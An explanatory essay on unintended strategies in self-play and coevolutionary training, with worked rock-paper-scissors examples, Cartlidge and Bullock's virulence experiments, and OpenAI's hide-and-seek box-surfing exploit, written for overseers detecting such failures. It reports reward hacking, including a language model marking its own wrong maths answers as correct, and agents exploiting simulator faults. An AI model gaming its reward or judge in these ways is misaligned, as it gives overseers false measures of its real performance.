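# Unintended Strategies in Self-Play Training and How Overseers Can Catch Them

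## Self-play, autocurricula and unintended strategies

Self-play trains an artificial learner against copies of itself, its own past versions, or other learners that train at the same time. TD-Gammon, the first program to play competitively against expert backgammon players, learned this way in the 1990s. So did AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. Researchers now use the method on language models too, some of which write their own training tasks and then attempt them.

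Self-play is appealing because the learners supply each other's opponents and exercises, so nobody has to design them. This also makes the results hard to predict. Self-play has produced strategies that no designer asked for, and long stretches of training in which the scores looked good but the players did not improve.

### The basic terms in one small game

Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In this game it consists of three probabilities, such as 60% for rock and 20% each for paper and scissors. A *reward* is the number a learner receives for what it did, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rock-paper-scissors is *zero-sum* because the two players' rewards always add up to zero. *Reinforcement learning* changes the policy by trial and error to raise the learner's expected reward. In longer games, the learner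 adds up rewards over many moves, usually with later ones counting for less. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general mathematics.

If the learner throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $p_R, p_P, p_S$, and the opponent with probabilities $q_R, q_P, q_S$, the learner's expected reward per round is

$$p_R(q_S - q_P) + p_P(q_R - q_S) + p_S(q_P - q_R).$$

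Each bracket is the chance that a throw wins minus the chance that it loses. Against the rock-heavy policy above, paper averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.4. Always throwing paper is therefore the *best response*, the policy with the highest average score against that opponent.

In self-play, the opponent changes during training. Zhang and colleagues describe the many versions of the method with one loop. The trainer keeps a collection of policies, draws opponents from it, trains a policy against them, adds the result to the collection, and then decides how to draw opponents next time. The simplest version always draws the latest copy. Others draw from all the copies so far, and this choice matters a great deal.

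### Opponents as a source of problems

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use an imagined one-player version of Go to show what an opponent adds. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

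An *autocurriculum* is the sequence of new problems that learners create for each other as they adapt to one another. In rock-paper-scissors the sequence is short. A learner that throws mostly rock makes paper worth learning, which makes scissors worth learning, and then rock again. In chess or Go the sequence can continue for a very long time, partly because a player has to learn how to carry out a strategy as well as which strategy to choose.

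*Coevolution* is the same arrangement with evolution in place of learning. Each population's success depends on another population that is also evolving, as with predators and prey. In the 1990s, computer scientists simulated coevolution with populations of small programs and encountered many of the failures that still occur in self-play.

Autocurricula and coevolving populations both lack a fixed measure of progress. A robot learning to cross an empty room can be judged by how fast it crosses. When the task is to beat an opponent, the trainer has only *relative fitness*, a score against the current opponents. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter on coevolutionary algorithms, attributes the difficulty of judging their progress to this "lack of an explicit yardstick".

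By the formula above, always throwing paper scores an average of 0.4 a round against opponents who throw 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. If those opponents drift to 20% rock and 60% scissors, the same policy loses an average of 0.4 a round. When a learner plays its own current copy, both sides have the same probabilities, so the terms cancel and the average score is zero whatever the policy. A learner that always throws paper therefore gets the same self-play score as one that mixes all three evenly, even though scissors beats the first every round and no opponent can beat the second on average. The two policies differ in *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent could win against a policy beyond the value of the game, and the self-play score doesn't measure it.

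### Four things that people run together

An *unintended strategy* is learned behaviour that earns reward in a way the designers did not foresee or want. Three different things fit this definition, and people often apply the term to a fourth that is not a strategy.

- A legal strategy that nobody foresaw. AlphaZero gives up chess pieces for a positional advantage in ways that surprised human players, and Leibo and colleagues note that professional chess has felt the influence.
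- An environment exploit, which relies on a fault or loose rule in the simulator. In a hide-and-seek game that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, seekers ride on top of boxes into the hiders' shelter, because the simulator lets an agent push itself along without its feet on the ground.
- An exploit of the judge or reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had one language model answer school maths problems and mark its own answers; the share it passed rose from 72% to 94% while the share that was right stayed near 20%.
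- A failure of the training process. Two rock-paper-scissors learners chase each other from rock to paper to scissors and back, and neither ends up harder to beat.

Distinguishing these cases matters in practice because they call for different responses. A surprising sacrifice in chess needs no fix. Box-riding requires a change to the simulator, an exploitable judge requires a different judge, and endless chasing requires different opponents or a different learning rule. Replacing one part and retraining is also a decent way to identify the problem. Zhou replaced the judge with an answer key and kept the algorithm and data the same. The inflated marks disappeared and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the judge was the problem.

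(The size of Zhou's effect depends on a setting that held the model's reasoning down and kept most of its answers wrong. The gap between marks and truth can never exceed the share of wrong answers, and when the model could reason step by step the gap shrank to roughly 9 to 13 points.)

The literature on *reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, mostly covers exploits of the evaluator and of the environment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts these on different levels. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly separates flawed reward signals from gaps in the learning environment, but concedes that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and rules together define the task. That seems right, since a rock-paper-scissors simulator that accepts late throws could be said to have either a bug or an incomplete scoring rule. The distinction matters little for a single exploit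 like this, but it does matter when failures are counted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, warns against pooling the different mechanisms into one rate.

### How this differs from gaming a fixed objective

The standard definition of specification gaming, from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This definition requires only one learner and one objective. For example, a student who copies homework to get a good mark is gaming the marking scheme, which does not change in response.

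When an agent trains against an opponent, the reward for exploiting an unchanged loophole can grow as the opponent gets better at the real game. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors simulator has a bug that lets a player who waits a moment see the other's throw, and so win every round. Against an opponent who always throws rock, waiting gains nothing, because paper already wins every round. Against the rock-heavy policy, the best reply without the bug averages 0.4 and waiting earns 1, a gain of 0.6. Against an opponent who picks each throw at random with equal probability, every policy that doesn't use the bug averages zero, so waiting gains a full point.

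In hide-and-seek, box-riding appeared only after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. An inspection before then would have found two fairly well-behaved teams. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, formally state the general worry that an observer at time $t$ may correctly judge the expected harm of a system's next outputs to be below some threshold, even though later outputs exceed it. They are describing systems that keep producing novelty without a fixed goal. Self-play in a game is a milder case, because the rule for winning stays fixed and only the winning behaviour changes. Even so, a system that passes an inspection may become unsafe with further training.

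The contrast is easy to overstate, because exploits also become more common without an opponent when a learner gets more training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open models and finds that reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. An opponent can also suppress exploits as well as encourage them. If one player gains from a bug, the other earns reward for shutting it down, provided the rules give it a way to do so. In Zhou's experiment, the judge earned nothing for catching a wrong answer, so no one had that incentive.

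### Where an arms race can end

Biologists were already asking in the 1970s where such contests lead. An arms race, as Dawkins and Krebs (1979) define it in *Arms races between and within species*, starts when an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which evolves a counter-adaptation, which changes the pressure on the original lineage, and so on. They describe four ways it can turn out:

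1. One side drives the other to extinction.
2. One side reaches its optimum and so prevents the other from reaching its own.
3. Both sides reach a mutual local optimum, where no small change helps either of them. Flowers and bees are the example.
4. There is no stable end, and the two sides cycle continuously.

Escalation is a stage on the way to one of these endings, none of which is steady improvement on both sides. Self-play that keeps making players better, as a designer might hope, would be an exception.

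The list also applies to machines, with some adjustment. Trainers usually keep both sides in training however badly one does, so neither goes extinct. The closest equivalent is *disengagement*, in which one side wins every contest and the scores no longer show which learners are better. The equivalent of a mutual local optimum is a *mediocre stable state*, in which learners stop improving well short of good play. *Cycling* keeps its name, and it was the usual outcome of early experiments with competing robots. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), those experiments produced real progress at first, but the robots then kept abandoning and rediscovering the same strategies.

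Dawkins and Krebs also note that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They call this the life-dinner principle, because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. In self-play, unlike in nature, the trainer sets this imbalance through the rewards and the amount of practice each side gets. Dawkins and Krebs were careful not to claim that most evolution comes from arms races, and they present their four endings as possibilities, without saying how likely each one is.

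### What an overseer can see and change

*Overseers* here are the people and tools that watch a training run and can change or stop it. The reward is the easiest thing to watch, but for the reasons above it may mean very little. Overseers can also save old versions of the players and make them play each other, or replay recorded games. They can track particular actions, as Baker and colleagues did when they measured how far boxes and ramps moved. With language models, they can read the tasks a model proposes and the reasoning it writes, and with any neural network they can try to interpret its internal activity.

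Overseers can also use a check that is kept out of training. Zhou's answer key was such a check. The judge never saw it and it did not affect the model's reward, so training could not push the model's answers towards it. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play with language models stays in mathematics and code, because automatic checkers give reliable rewards there. Independent checks are harder to find in other domains.

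Overseers choose the opponents and how often each one appears. They also choose the tasks or, when a model writes the tasks, the filter that admits them. In *Search Self-play* (2025), for example, proposed questions have to pass a check against retrieved documents. Overseers can also rewrite the simulator or the reward. In hide-and-seek, a team gains one point at a time while hidden and loses one at a time while exposed, and an agent that strays too far from the play area loses ten. Finally, overseers can stop the run or go back to an earlier version. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends work on more varied co-players for testing and more careful design of training environments, but calls measuring and shaping such pressures an open problem.

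Each of these changes risks suppressing useful strategies too, because the same kind of search produces both box-riding and AlphaZero's sacrifices. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes this as a tension between creativity and control. An overseer who restricts training until nothing surprising happens will probably also lose the novel strategies that self-play was meant to find.

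### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied unintended strategies in self-play in four main ways, and how much weight each kind of result deserves depends on the question. In small models, researchers can often compute how good each player is, which nobody can do for a large system. They can use such a model to prove that a mechanism is enough to cause a failure, but not to estimate how often that failure happens in practice.

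Records of large training runs show that a strategy appeared and what preceded it. One run is enough to show that the strategy is possible, but it seldom shows why the strategy appeared, because many conditions changed during training and few groups can afford to repeat the run many times.

Controlled experiments come closest to establishing causes. The researcher changes one factor, such as the choice of opponents, holds the rest fixed, and repeats the training from several random seeds. The result holds for that environment, and how well it generalizes is a matter of judgement until someone repeats the experiment in another.

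In adversarial tests, researchers freeze a finished player and train an attacker solely to beat it. If the attacker wins reliably, the player has a weakness, however strong it looked against its usual opponents. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the player is sound, because a different attacker or a longer search might have succeeded. The attacker's winnings therefore give only a lower bound on the player's exploitability.

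## How competitive training goes wrong in small models

From the 1990s on, computer scientists studied competitive training in games simple enough that they knew every player's true quality, while the training algorithm received only wins and losses. Four failures recur in this work: cycling, disengagement, mediocre stable states and overspecialisation. They have different causes, and fixing one can cause another. Researchers are still working on these problems. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) lists cycling and detachment between populations among the obstacles to stable training.

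### Cycling

Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors against itself, starting with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. In each generation, a random half of the players switch to the throw that scores best against the current mix.

| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | paper | 0.40 |
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% | scissors | 0.30 |
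| 2 | 15% | 30% | 55% | rock | 0.25 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 15% | 27.5% | paper | 0.30 |

By generation 3 the population is almost back where it began. If the process continues, it settles into a permanent loop in which the leading throw always has four sevenths of the population, about 57%. The last column is also the population's exploitability, because the value of the game is zero. Exploitability stays at about 0.29 in the loop, but would be zero for an even mix.

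Each generation beats the one before it, by an average of 0.2 a round for generation 1, 0.15 for generation 2, and 0.125 for generation 3. But generation 2 loses to generation 0 by 0.1 a round. A trainer who tested each version only against its predecessor would miss this cycle, which is why plots of current players against their ancestors are useful.

Self-play relies on an assumption that fails here, namely that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, work out when it holds. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average margin by which player $v$ beats player $w$, with a negative number for a loss. In a *transitive* game every player has a rating $f$, and the margin is simply the difference in ratings:

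$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

In a *cyclic* game, each player's margins average to zero over all opponents, so a player that beats one opponent must lose to another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

Suppose that, among three players, A beats B by 3 points on average, B beats C by 3, and A beats C by 3. Each player's rating is its average result against the group, counting a zero against itself, which gives 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. The differences between these ratings give predicted margins of 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 4 for A over C. Each player does 1 point better than predicted against one opponent: A against B, B against C, and C against A. These deviations form a small rock-paper-scissors cycle, even though A is clearly the best player.

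If the ratings stay the same but the cyclic part rises from 1 to 5, A beats B by 7, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. A still has the highest rating, but a learner that always switches to the best reply goes from C to B to A and back to C. This happens whenever the cyclic part exceeds 4, the rating gap between A and C.

*Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) explains that the same separation works for any table of head-to-head results. According to *A-PSRO* (2023), real games typically have both parts, and learners that follow the gradient of their score often stagnate in the cyclic one. A game can have a cyclic part even when its current players form a clear ranking. For example, if the only players are rock and paper, paper ranks above rock, and the cycle appears only when scissors is added.

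On the other hand, a game can contain loops that training never gets caught in. In Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), the players are numbers or sets of numbers, and higher is better. In one version, each player is a pair of numbers, and a match compares only the number on which the two players are closer. The pair (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) because they are closer on the first number, (−1, 2) beats (2, 1) because they are closer on the second, and (2, 1) beats (0, 0) because it is higher on both. Watson and Pollack used games like this to show how a population can cycle through the same players while every step looks like an improvement.

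But Funes and Pujals prove in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution* that a very simple learner, a *hill-climber*, makes steady progress in this same game. It makes a small random change to the current player and keeps the changed copy if it beats the original. Half of all small changes produce a winner. Half of the winners improve on both numbers, and the other half gain on one number but lose more on the other. On average, both numbers still go up.

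In general, Funes and Pujals's hill-climber moves in the direction of the average winning change. If that average is exactly zero, the player wanders at random forever, even with a larger population. In deceptive games, the average points the wrong way, and later players become almost certain to lose to early ones. Funes and Pujals note that an average of exactly zero, which requires perfect balance, has probability zero among all possible games of this kind. But people often balance competitive games on purpose, and rock-paper-scissors is perfectly balanced.

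Competitive training can also find a good strategy and then fail to keep it. When Funes and Pujals confine the numbers to a bounded region that has a best player, the hill-climber gets close to that player but never settles on it. Benford and Lehre have since developed a method for proving when a coevolutionary algorithm reliably keeps an equilibrium it has found.

*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes forgetting as another cause of cycling, besides loops among strategies. If players score only by beating current opponents, they can lose a skill once the opponents that required it are gone, and then have to relearn it. Resource demands can also cause cycling. In an example from Dawkins and Krebs, predators grow big enough to swallow their prey, and prey grow too big to swallow. Eventually one side can't sustain further growth. The other then no longer benefits from a size that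 takes many resources to maintain, so it shrinks, and the race can start again.

Cycles also occur in the wild. Cartlidge describes the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak matings in orange-throated males' large territories. Over six years, biologists saw each type in turn become more common and then decline.

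### Disengagement

In disengagement, one side wins every contest, so the scores no longer separate better replies from worse ones, as they still do during a cycle. The signal weakens well before that point. Balduzzi and colleagues note that under the Elo rating system used in chess, training against a much weaker opponent teaches a player almost nothing. If the chance of winning is $P$, a small gain in rating raises it in proportion to $P(1-P)$. This product is 0.25 between equals and 0.0099 for a player who already wins 99% of games, so the same gain in rating raises the second player's chance of winning by about 25 times less.

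Many coevolutionary systems pit hosts, which solve problems, against parasites, which pose them. In a well-known early example that Cartlidge recounts, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. With random lists as tests, his best network for 16 items needed 64 comparisons. Most networks soon sorted most of the lists, so the tests no longer separated better networks from worse ones. Hillis then evolved the lists too, as parasites that scored by defeating the networks, and got down to 61 comparisons, one more than the best known solution. The two sides are rarely evenly matched. At the start, it is much easier to find a difficult list than a network that can handle difficult lists.

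Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, built this kind of imbalance into a game called Counting Ones. They evolved two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 bits that all started at zero. The goal was to have as many ones as possible, but the algorithm selected strings using only their scores in matches. Each string played five random opponents from the other population, earning one point for having more ones and half a point for a draw. To produce each member of the next generation, the algorithm drew five strings and copied the highest scorer, with a 3% chance of mutating each bit.

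The imbalance came from the mutations. A mutating bit became a one with probability 0.5 in hosts and 0.75 in parasites. Without selection, hosts would therefore drift towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75.

In a typical run, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175, and again between generations 250 and 500. During these periods, every parasite beat every host it met, so all the parasites had one score and all the hosts another, and the algorithm in effect chose parents at random. The number of ones in both populations then fell. With these settings, a population's lead over its drift level shrinks by an average of 3% a generation without selection, so half of it is gone in about 23 generations. Even the shorter period of disengagement was long enough to undo much of what selection had achieved.

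Hosts needed luck to become competitive with parasites again. If every bit drifts independently, a parasite has on average about 25 more ones than a host, and the standard deviation of that difference is only 6.6, so a host that can win even one contest is very rare.

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to stop giving the most successful parasites the highest fitness. They let $x$ be a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation, and set its fitness to

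$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

Fitness peaks at $x=\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the virulence. Rewriting the formula as $1-(1-x/\lambda)^2$ makes the peak easier to see.

| Parasite's relative score | $\lambda = 1$ (maximum) | $\lambda = 0.75$ (moderate) | $\lambda = 0.5$ (null) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.75$ | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.75 |
| $x = 1$ | 1 | 0.889 | 0 |

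At maximum virulence, the parasite that wins most is the fittest. At moderate virulence, its fitness is 0.889, while a parasite that wins three quarters as often has a fitness of 1. Even this small difference affects selection, because the algorithm always copies the fittest of the five strings it draws. At null virulence, the parasite that wins most has a fitness of zero, the same as one that never wins.

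A parasite that sometimes loses is useful to the hosts because their scores against it differ. If it beats all of them, they all get the same score, and a host with 70 ones is no more likely to reproduce than a host with 50. If the better hosts beat it, they have more offspring, and the host population improves, which gives the parasites stronger opponents.

Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random seed but switched to moderate virulence at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not happen. With moderate virulence from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout, and both reached a consistently high number of ones. The switch must come before disengagement because the formula cannot end it. Once every parasite wins every contest, they all have $x = 1$ and therefore equal fitness, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

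Parasites can also be too mild. At null virulence, a parasite that gains extra ones wins too often and so has fewer offspring. The parasites therefore stop getting harder to beat, which leaves little selection pressure on the hosts to improve beyond them. Both sides stay closely matched but well short of the best level. The right value of $\lambda$ probably changes during a run, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no successful way to adjust it automatically. Cartlidge's 2004 thesis extended the tests to sorting networks and reported that reduced virulence outperformed the only known competing methods.

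How easily selection vanishes depends on the settings. Cartlidge and Bullock chose the bias, and they found that disengagement was less likely with larger populations or more opponents per string. However, the pattern persisted across mutation rates from 0.5% to 5% and when the algorithm drew anywhere from 2 to 15 strings for each selection.

### Mediocre stable states

Two competing populations can each win about half the time and still stop improving, a problem Ficici and Pollack wrote about in 1998. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) says that a designer has to avoid both the collapse of one side and a stable equilibrium in which neither side innovates. Some later work suggests that mixing cooperation with competition helps.

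Cartlidge and Bullock produced such an equilibrium in a matching game. It has two populations of 50 random strings, again with 100 bits each, and every host meets ten parasites. The host tries to match the parasite's bits, and the parasite tries to avoid a match. Only some positions count. If the parasite has $n$ ones, the game uses the positions of those ones with probability

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(\frac{n-50}{7}\right)\right]$$

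and the positions of its zeros otherwise. The host wins if it matches at least 30 of them. For a parasite with 50 ones this is a coin toss, while for one with 57 ones the game uses the ones about 88% of the time. A host that consists entirely of ones wins whenever the game uses the ones of such parasites, and loses whenever it uses their zeros.

Cartlidge and Bullock tried reduced virulence in this game alongside a more common technique, *resource sharing*. Under resource sharing, each opponent is worth one point, which is split among the players that beat it. This favours players that beat opponents few others can beat, which keeps the population varied.

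| Virulence | Resource sharing | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | No | The populations cycle between ones and zeros, and sometimes disengage |
| Maximum | Yes | Hosts split into two groups of specialists and stay that way |
| Null | No | Hosts become generalists |
| Null | Yes | Hosts split into specialists, then become generalists |

Resource sharing alone stopped the cycling but led to a mediocre stable state. One group of hosts specialised in ones and the other in zeros. Parasites settled at about 50 ones, because one of the groups could easily beat any parasite that leaned either way. The hosts together won about half their contests, but each host was helpless whenever the game used the bit it had not specialised in.

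A host with ones and zeros in the same places as many of the parasites would do better, but it is hard to reach from a string of all ones. Against a parasite with 50 ones, a host with 50 ones in random places matches only about 25 ones and 25 zeros, so it usually loses whichever the game counts. Most paths from the all-ones specialist to the better generalist therefore pass through hosts that do worse than either.

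Null virulence ended the deadlock by changing the parasites' fitness rule. In the stable state, parasites won about half their contests. The new rule favoured those that won less often, which made them easier to match and reduced the advantage of specialising. The parasites did not become trivial opponents, because generalist hosts still penalised any that moved far from 50 ones.

The experiment also shows that variety among the learners is a poor measure of how well training is going. The stuck hosts were varied, since they formed two distinct groups, and random drift can make disengaged populations more varied too. The learners need variety in their scores.

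Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, offer a more general account of mediocre stable states. They treat learning as a second game, played between a teacher who gains by exposing the student's weaknesses and a student who gains by avoiding correction. In self-play, the learner takes both roles, and teacher and student can both do well by drawing every game, taking turns to lose on purpose, or always playing the same narrow style. They define mediocre stable states as equilibria of this second game. In their human example, a student answers every question correctly and gives the teacher good evaluations for not asking harder ones.

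This can happen without intent. In *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, Blair and Pollack trace it to a feedback loop. A chess program might play slightly better in closed positions, where pawns block the centre, than in open ones. Moves that close the position then win more often, so training strengthens them. The program gets more practice in closed positions and less in open ones, which widens the difference. An opponent can break the loop by becoming good at closed positions, so that steering into them no longer gives the program an advantage. But if the opponent also tends to close the position, its practice can reinforce the loop instead.

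TD-Gammon seemed to have avoided this problem, and Pollack and Blair wanted to know why. They took a backgammon network with 3,980 weights, all starting at zero, and trained it by hill-climbing. In each generation, the current champion played a challenger, which was a copy of it with slightly altered weights. If the challenger won enough games, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that TD-Gammon's creator, Gerald Tesauro, had trained on the preferences of human experts.

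The method was crude, so Pollack and Blair attributed much of its success to backgammon itself. The dice keep pushing play into unfamiliar positions, and games cannot end in a draw. Early mistakes seldom decide the game. A player's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, so almost every position offered something to learn from.

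In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, Tesauro objected that the hill-climber played substantially worse against Pubeval than his own 1992 networks did. He suspected that it had learned only a linear approximation to good play. His objection counts strongly against the idea that the learning method hardly mattered, but less against the observation that a very weak method kept improving in backgammon for a long time. Pollack and Blair did not change the rules and train again, so it is still a conjecture that the dice or the late reversals explain the improvement.

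The researchers required challengers to win by larger margins as training went on, and they chose when to increase the margin by watching the first run. When they trained ten more networks on the same schedule, only one was competitive. They then increased the margin only when challengers were succeeding more than 15% of the time, and all ten networks were competitive. The success or failure of a single run may therefore reflect its settings more than the game.

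Pollack and Blair also trained networks against fixed opponents from their original run. Learning against a weak opponent was fast at first and then tapered off, while learning against a strong one was slow at first and sped up as the chance of winning approached 50%. The fixed opponents caused a mild form of disengagement. Self-play did better than either, apparently because it kept the odds close to even throughout.

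### Overspecialisation

Cartlidge illustrates overspecialisation with tennis. If one population of players has slow reactions, the other can win by hitting the ball harder. Over time, the hard hitters may gain power but lose accuracy, agility and stamina, until an ordinary all-round player can beat them. *Overfitting* in machine learning is a similar problem, where a model adapts to quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

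If a fixed set of test players all happen to be right-handed, a learner can exploit that indefinitely. Evolving the opponents should help, because those that keep losing for the same reason should die out, but this works only if some lose less than others. When every opponent reacts slowly, none has an advantage over the others, and the weakness can persist.

A numbers game that Funes and Pujals credit to Bucci shows how this happens. Each player is again a pair of numbers, and a challenger wins if it is higher on *either* of them. The pair (11, 4) can therefore replace (10, 10), and (12, 0) can replace (11, 4). Each challenger wins, but the first number rises by only 2 while the second falls from 10 to 0. The original (10, 10) would beat (12, 0) as a challenger, which is one argument for keeping an archive of old players.

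Funes and Pujals prove that their hill-climber still improves on both numbers in this game, as long as random changes are equally likely in every direction. That condition is more favorable than usual, because most random changes to a good player make it worse. A skill that the current contests don't test will therefore tend to decay, much as the number of ones fell in Counting Ones when selection stopped. Here, though, the contests still produce winners and losers, and the scores look normal.

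Bucci and Pollack found, contrary to expectations, that this narrowing can be more troublesome than loops, and that it can occur even in games without loops. An overseer who has ruled out rock-paper-scissors relationships among the players has therefore not ruled out narrowing. Bucci and Pollack also proved that a large class of coevolutionary problems can be represented as numbers games with enough dimensions, so the mechanism is not limited to one toy example. The proof does not establish how many dimensions a game like Go would need, or how often training there would neglect one of them for long enough to matter.

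## The hide-and-seek experiment

In 2019, a team at OpenAI published the results of training simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other for hundreds of millions of games. Unlike the small number games, hide-and-seek has no direct measure of a player's quality, so the team had to use scores, object movements and the games themselves to work out what its agents had learned. The agents learned to build forts and break into them. They also found ways of winning that the team had not known its simulator allowed.

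### The game and the learners

Baker and colleagues built the game in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. At each later step, the hiders gain a point if all of them are out of sight and lose one if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. A hider team that stays hidden to the end therefore scores 144. Agents earn no points for touching boxes or ramps, so they have no reason to use them unless it helps them hide or seek.

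At each step, an agent can push itself in some direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

One neural network with 1.6 million parameters controls all the hiders and seekers, although each agent has its own view and memory. Giving each agent a separate network led to the same strategies but took more games. A second network, used only during training, estimates how many points an agent will go on to win. It receives the state of the whole arena, including what is behind walls. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent could see, the seekers still learned to use ramps, but with the same amount of computation, the hiders never learned to defend against them.

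The amount of data used in each update also mattered. The standard run used batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. Batches half that size needed only slightly more games, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents again failed to reach ramp defence in the games allotted. A group with a smaller budget could have run the same game, seen fewer strategies, and concluded that the simulator was sound.

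### Six strategies

| Stage | Who | Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | Early in training |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | 110 million |
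| 5. Box surfing | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the fort | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which includes interviews with two of the researchers. All the counts are approximate. In a separate measurement of training speed, the standard setup took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, rather than 110 million.

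The first four strategies did not surprise Baker and colleagues, who believed that ramp defence would be the last. The next strategy, surfing, appeared about 270 million games later. A cautious overseer who trained for three times as long as ramp defence had taken to appear would have stopped at 330 million games and reported four sensible strategies, with no sign of surfing. At the measured speed, surfing took about four days of training to appear.

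### Why box surfing worked

Ramp defence leaves the seekers unable to move or unlock the ramps, but they can still climb them. The boxes are too tall to climb from the floor, so a seeker drags an unlocked box to a locked ramp, walks up the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it and pushes itself towards the fort. The box slides along with it, keeping the seeker high enough to see over walls, and the seeker jumps in when it reaches the fort.

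A person standing on a crate cannot do this. To drive themselves forward they have to push the crate backward just as hard, and if they are also holding on to it, the two forces cancel. In the simulator, the move action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground, and nothing receives the opposite push. If the agent has mass $m$, the box has mass $M$, the push is $F$ and friction with the floor is $f$, the pair accelerates at

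$$a = \frac{F - f}{m + M}$$

whenever $F$ is larger than $f$. For the person on the crate, $F$ would be zero, because the forces between rider and crate add nothing to the motion of the two together.

The same rule works on the floor, where a walker who pushes backward gets an equal push forward. It gives the wrong result only for an agent that has left the floor, and agents had little reason to do that until they learned to use ramps. Even then, a seeker could carry a ramp to the fort until the hiders began to lock the ramps away.

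*AI Finds A Way* calls surfing a bug in the physics simulator. That seems slightly off, since MuJoCo was correctly moving the box under a force specified by the designers' movement rule. A better physics engine would therefore not have stopped surfing, but a rule that agents can push only against something solid would have.

The hiders could counter the exploit by locking boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. But the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence. Baker and colleagues think that small teams often ran out of time to lock everything. Competition therefore only partly suppressed the exploit, and locking boxes took preparation time that the hiders could have spent on their forts.

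### Running away and removing ramps

Early versions of the arena had no outer boundary. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the hiders learned to grab a movable wall during their head start and run backward behind it forever. They always won, which is a case of disengagement. The team enclosed the arena and added the ten-point penalty for straying outside an 18-metre square.

Hiders also found a fault in how MuJoCo handles contact between objects. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. This has the same effect as ramp defence, so an overseer could not tell from the score which of the two a team was using.

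### The food-protection game

Baker and colleagues tried several other games in the same simulator. In one, three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food, scattered over a large square in the middle of the arena, from two seekers. Each pellet a seeker collected gave every seeker three points and took three from every hider. The seekers could not move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and the hiders could not move for the last 60. The arena had seven long boxes, and the researchers expected the hiders to use them to build a big fort around as much of the food as possible.

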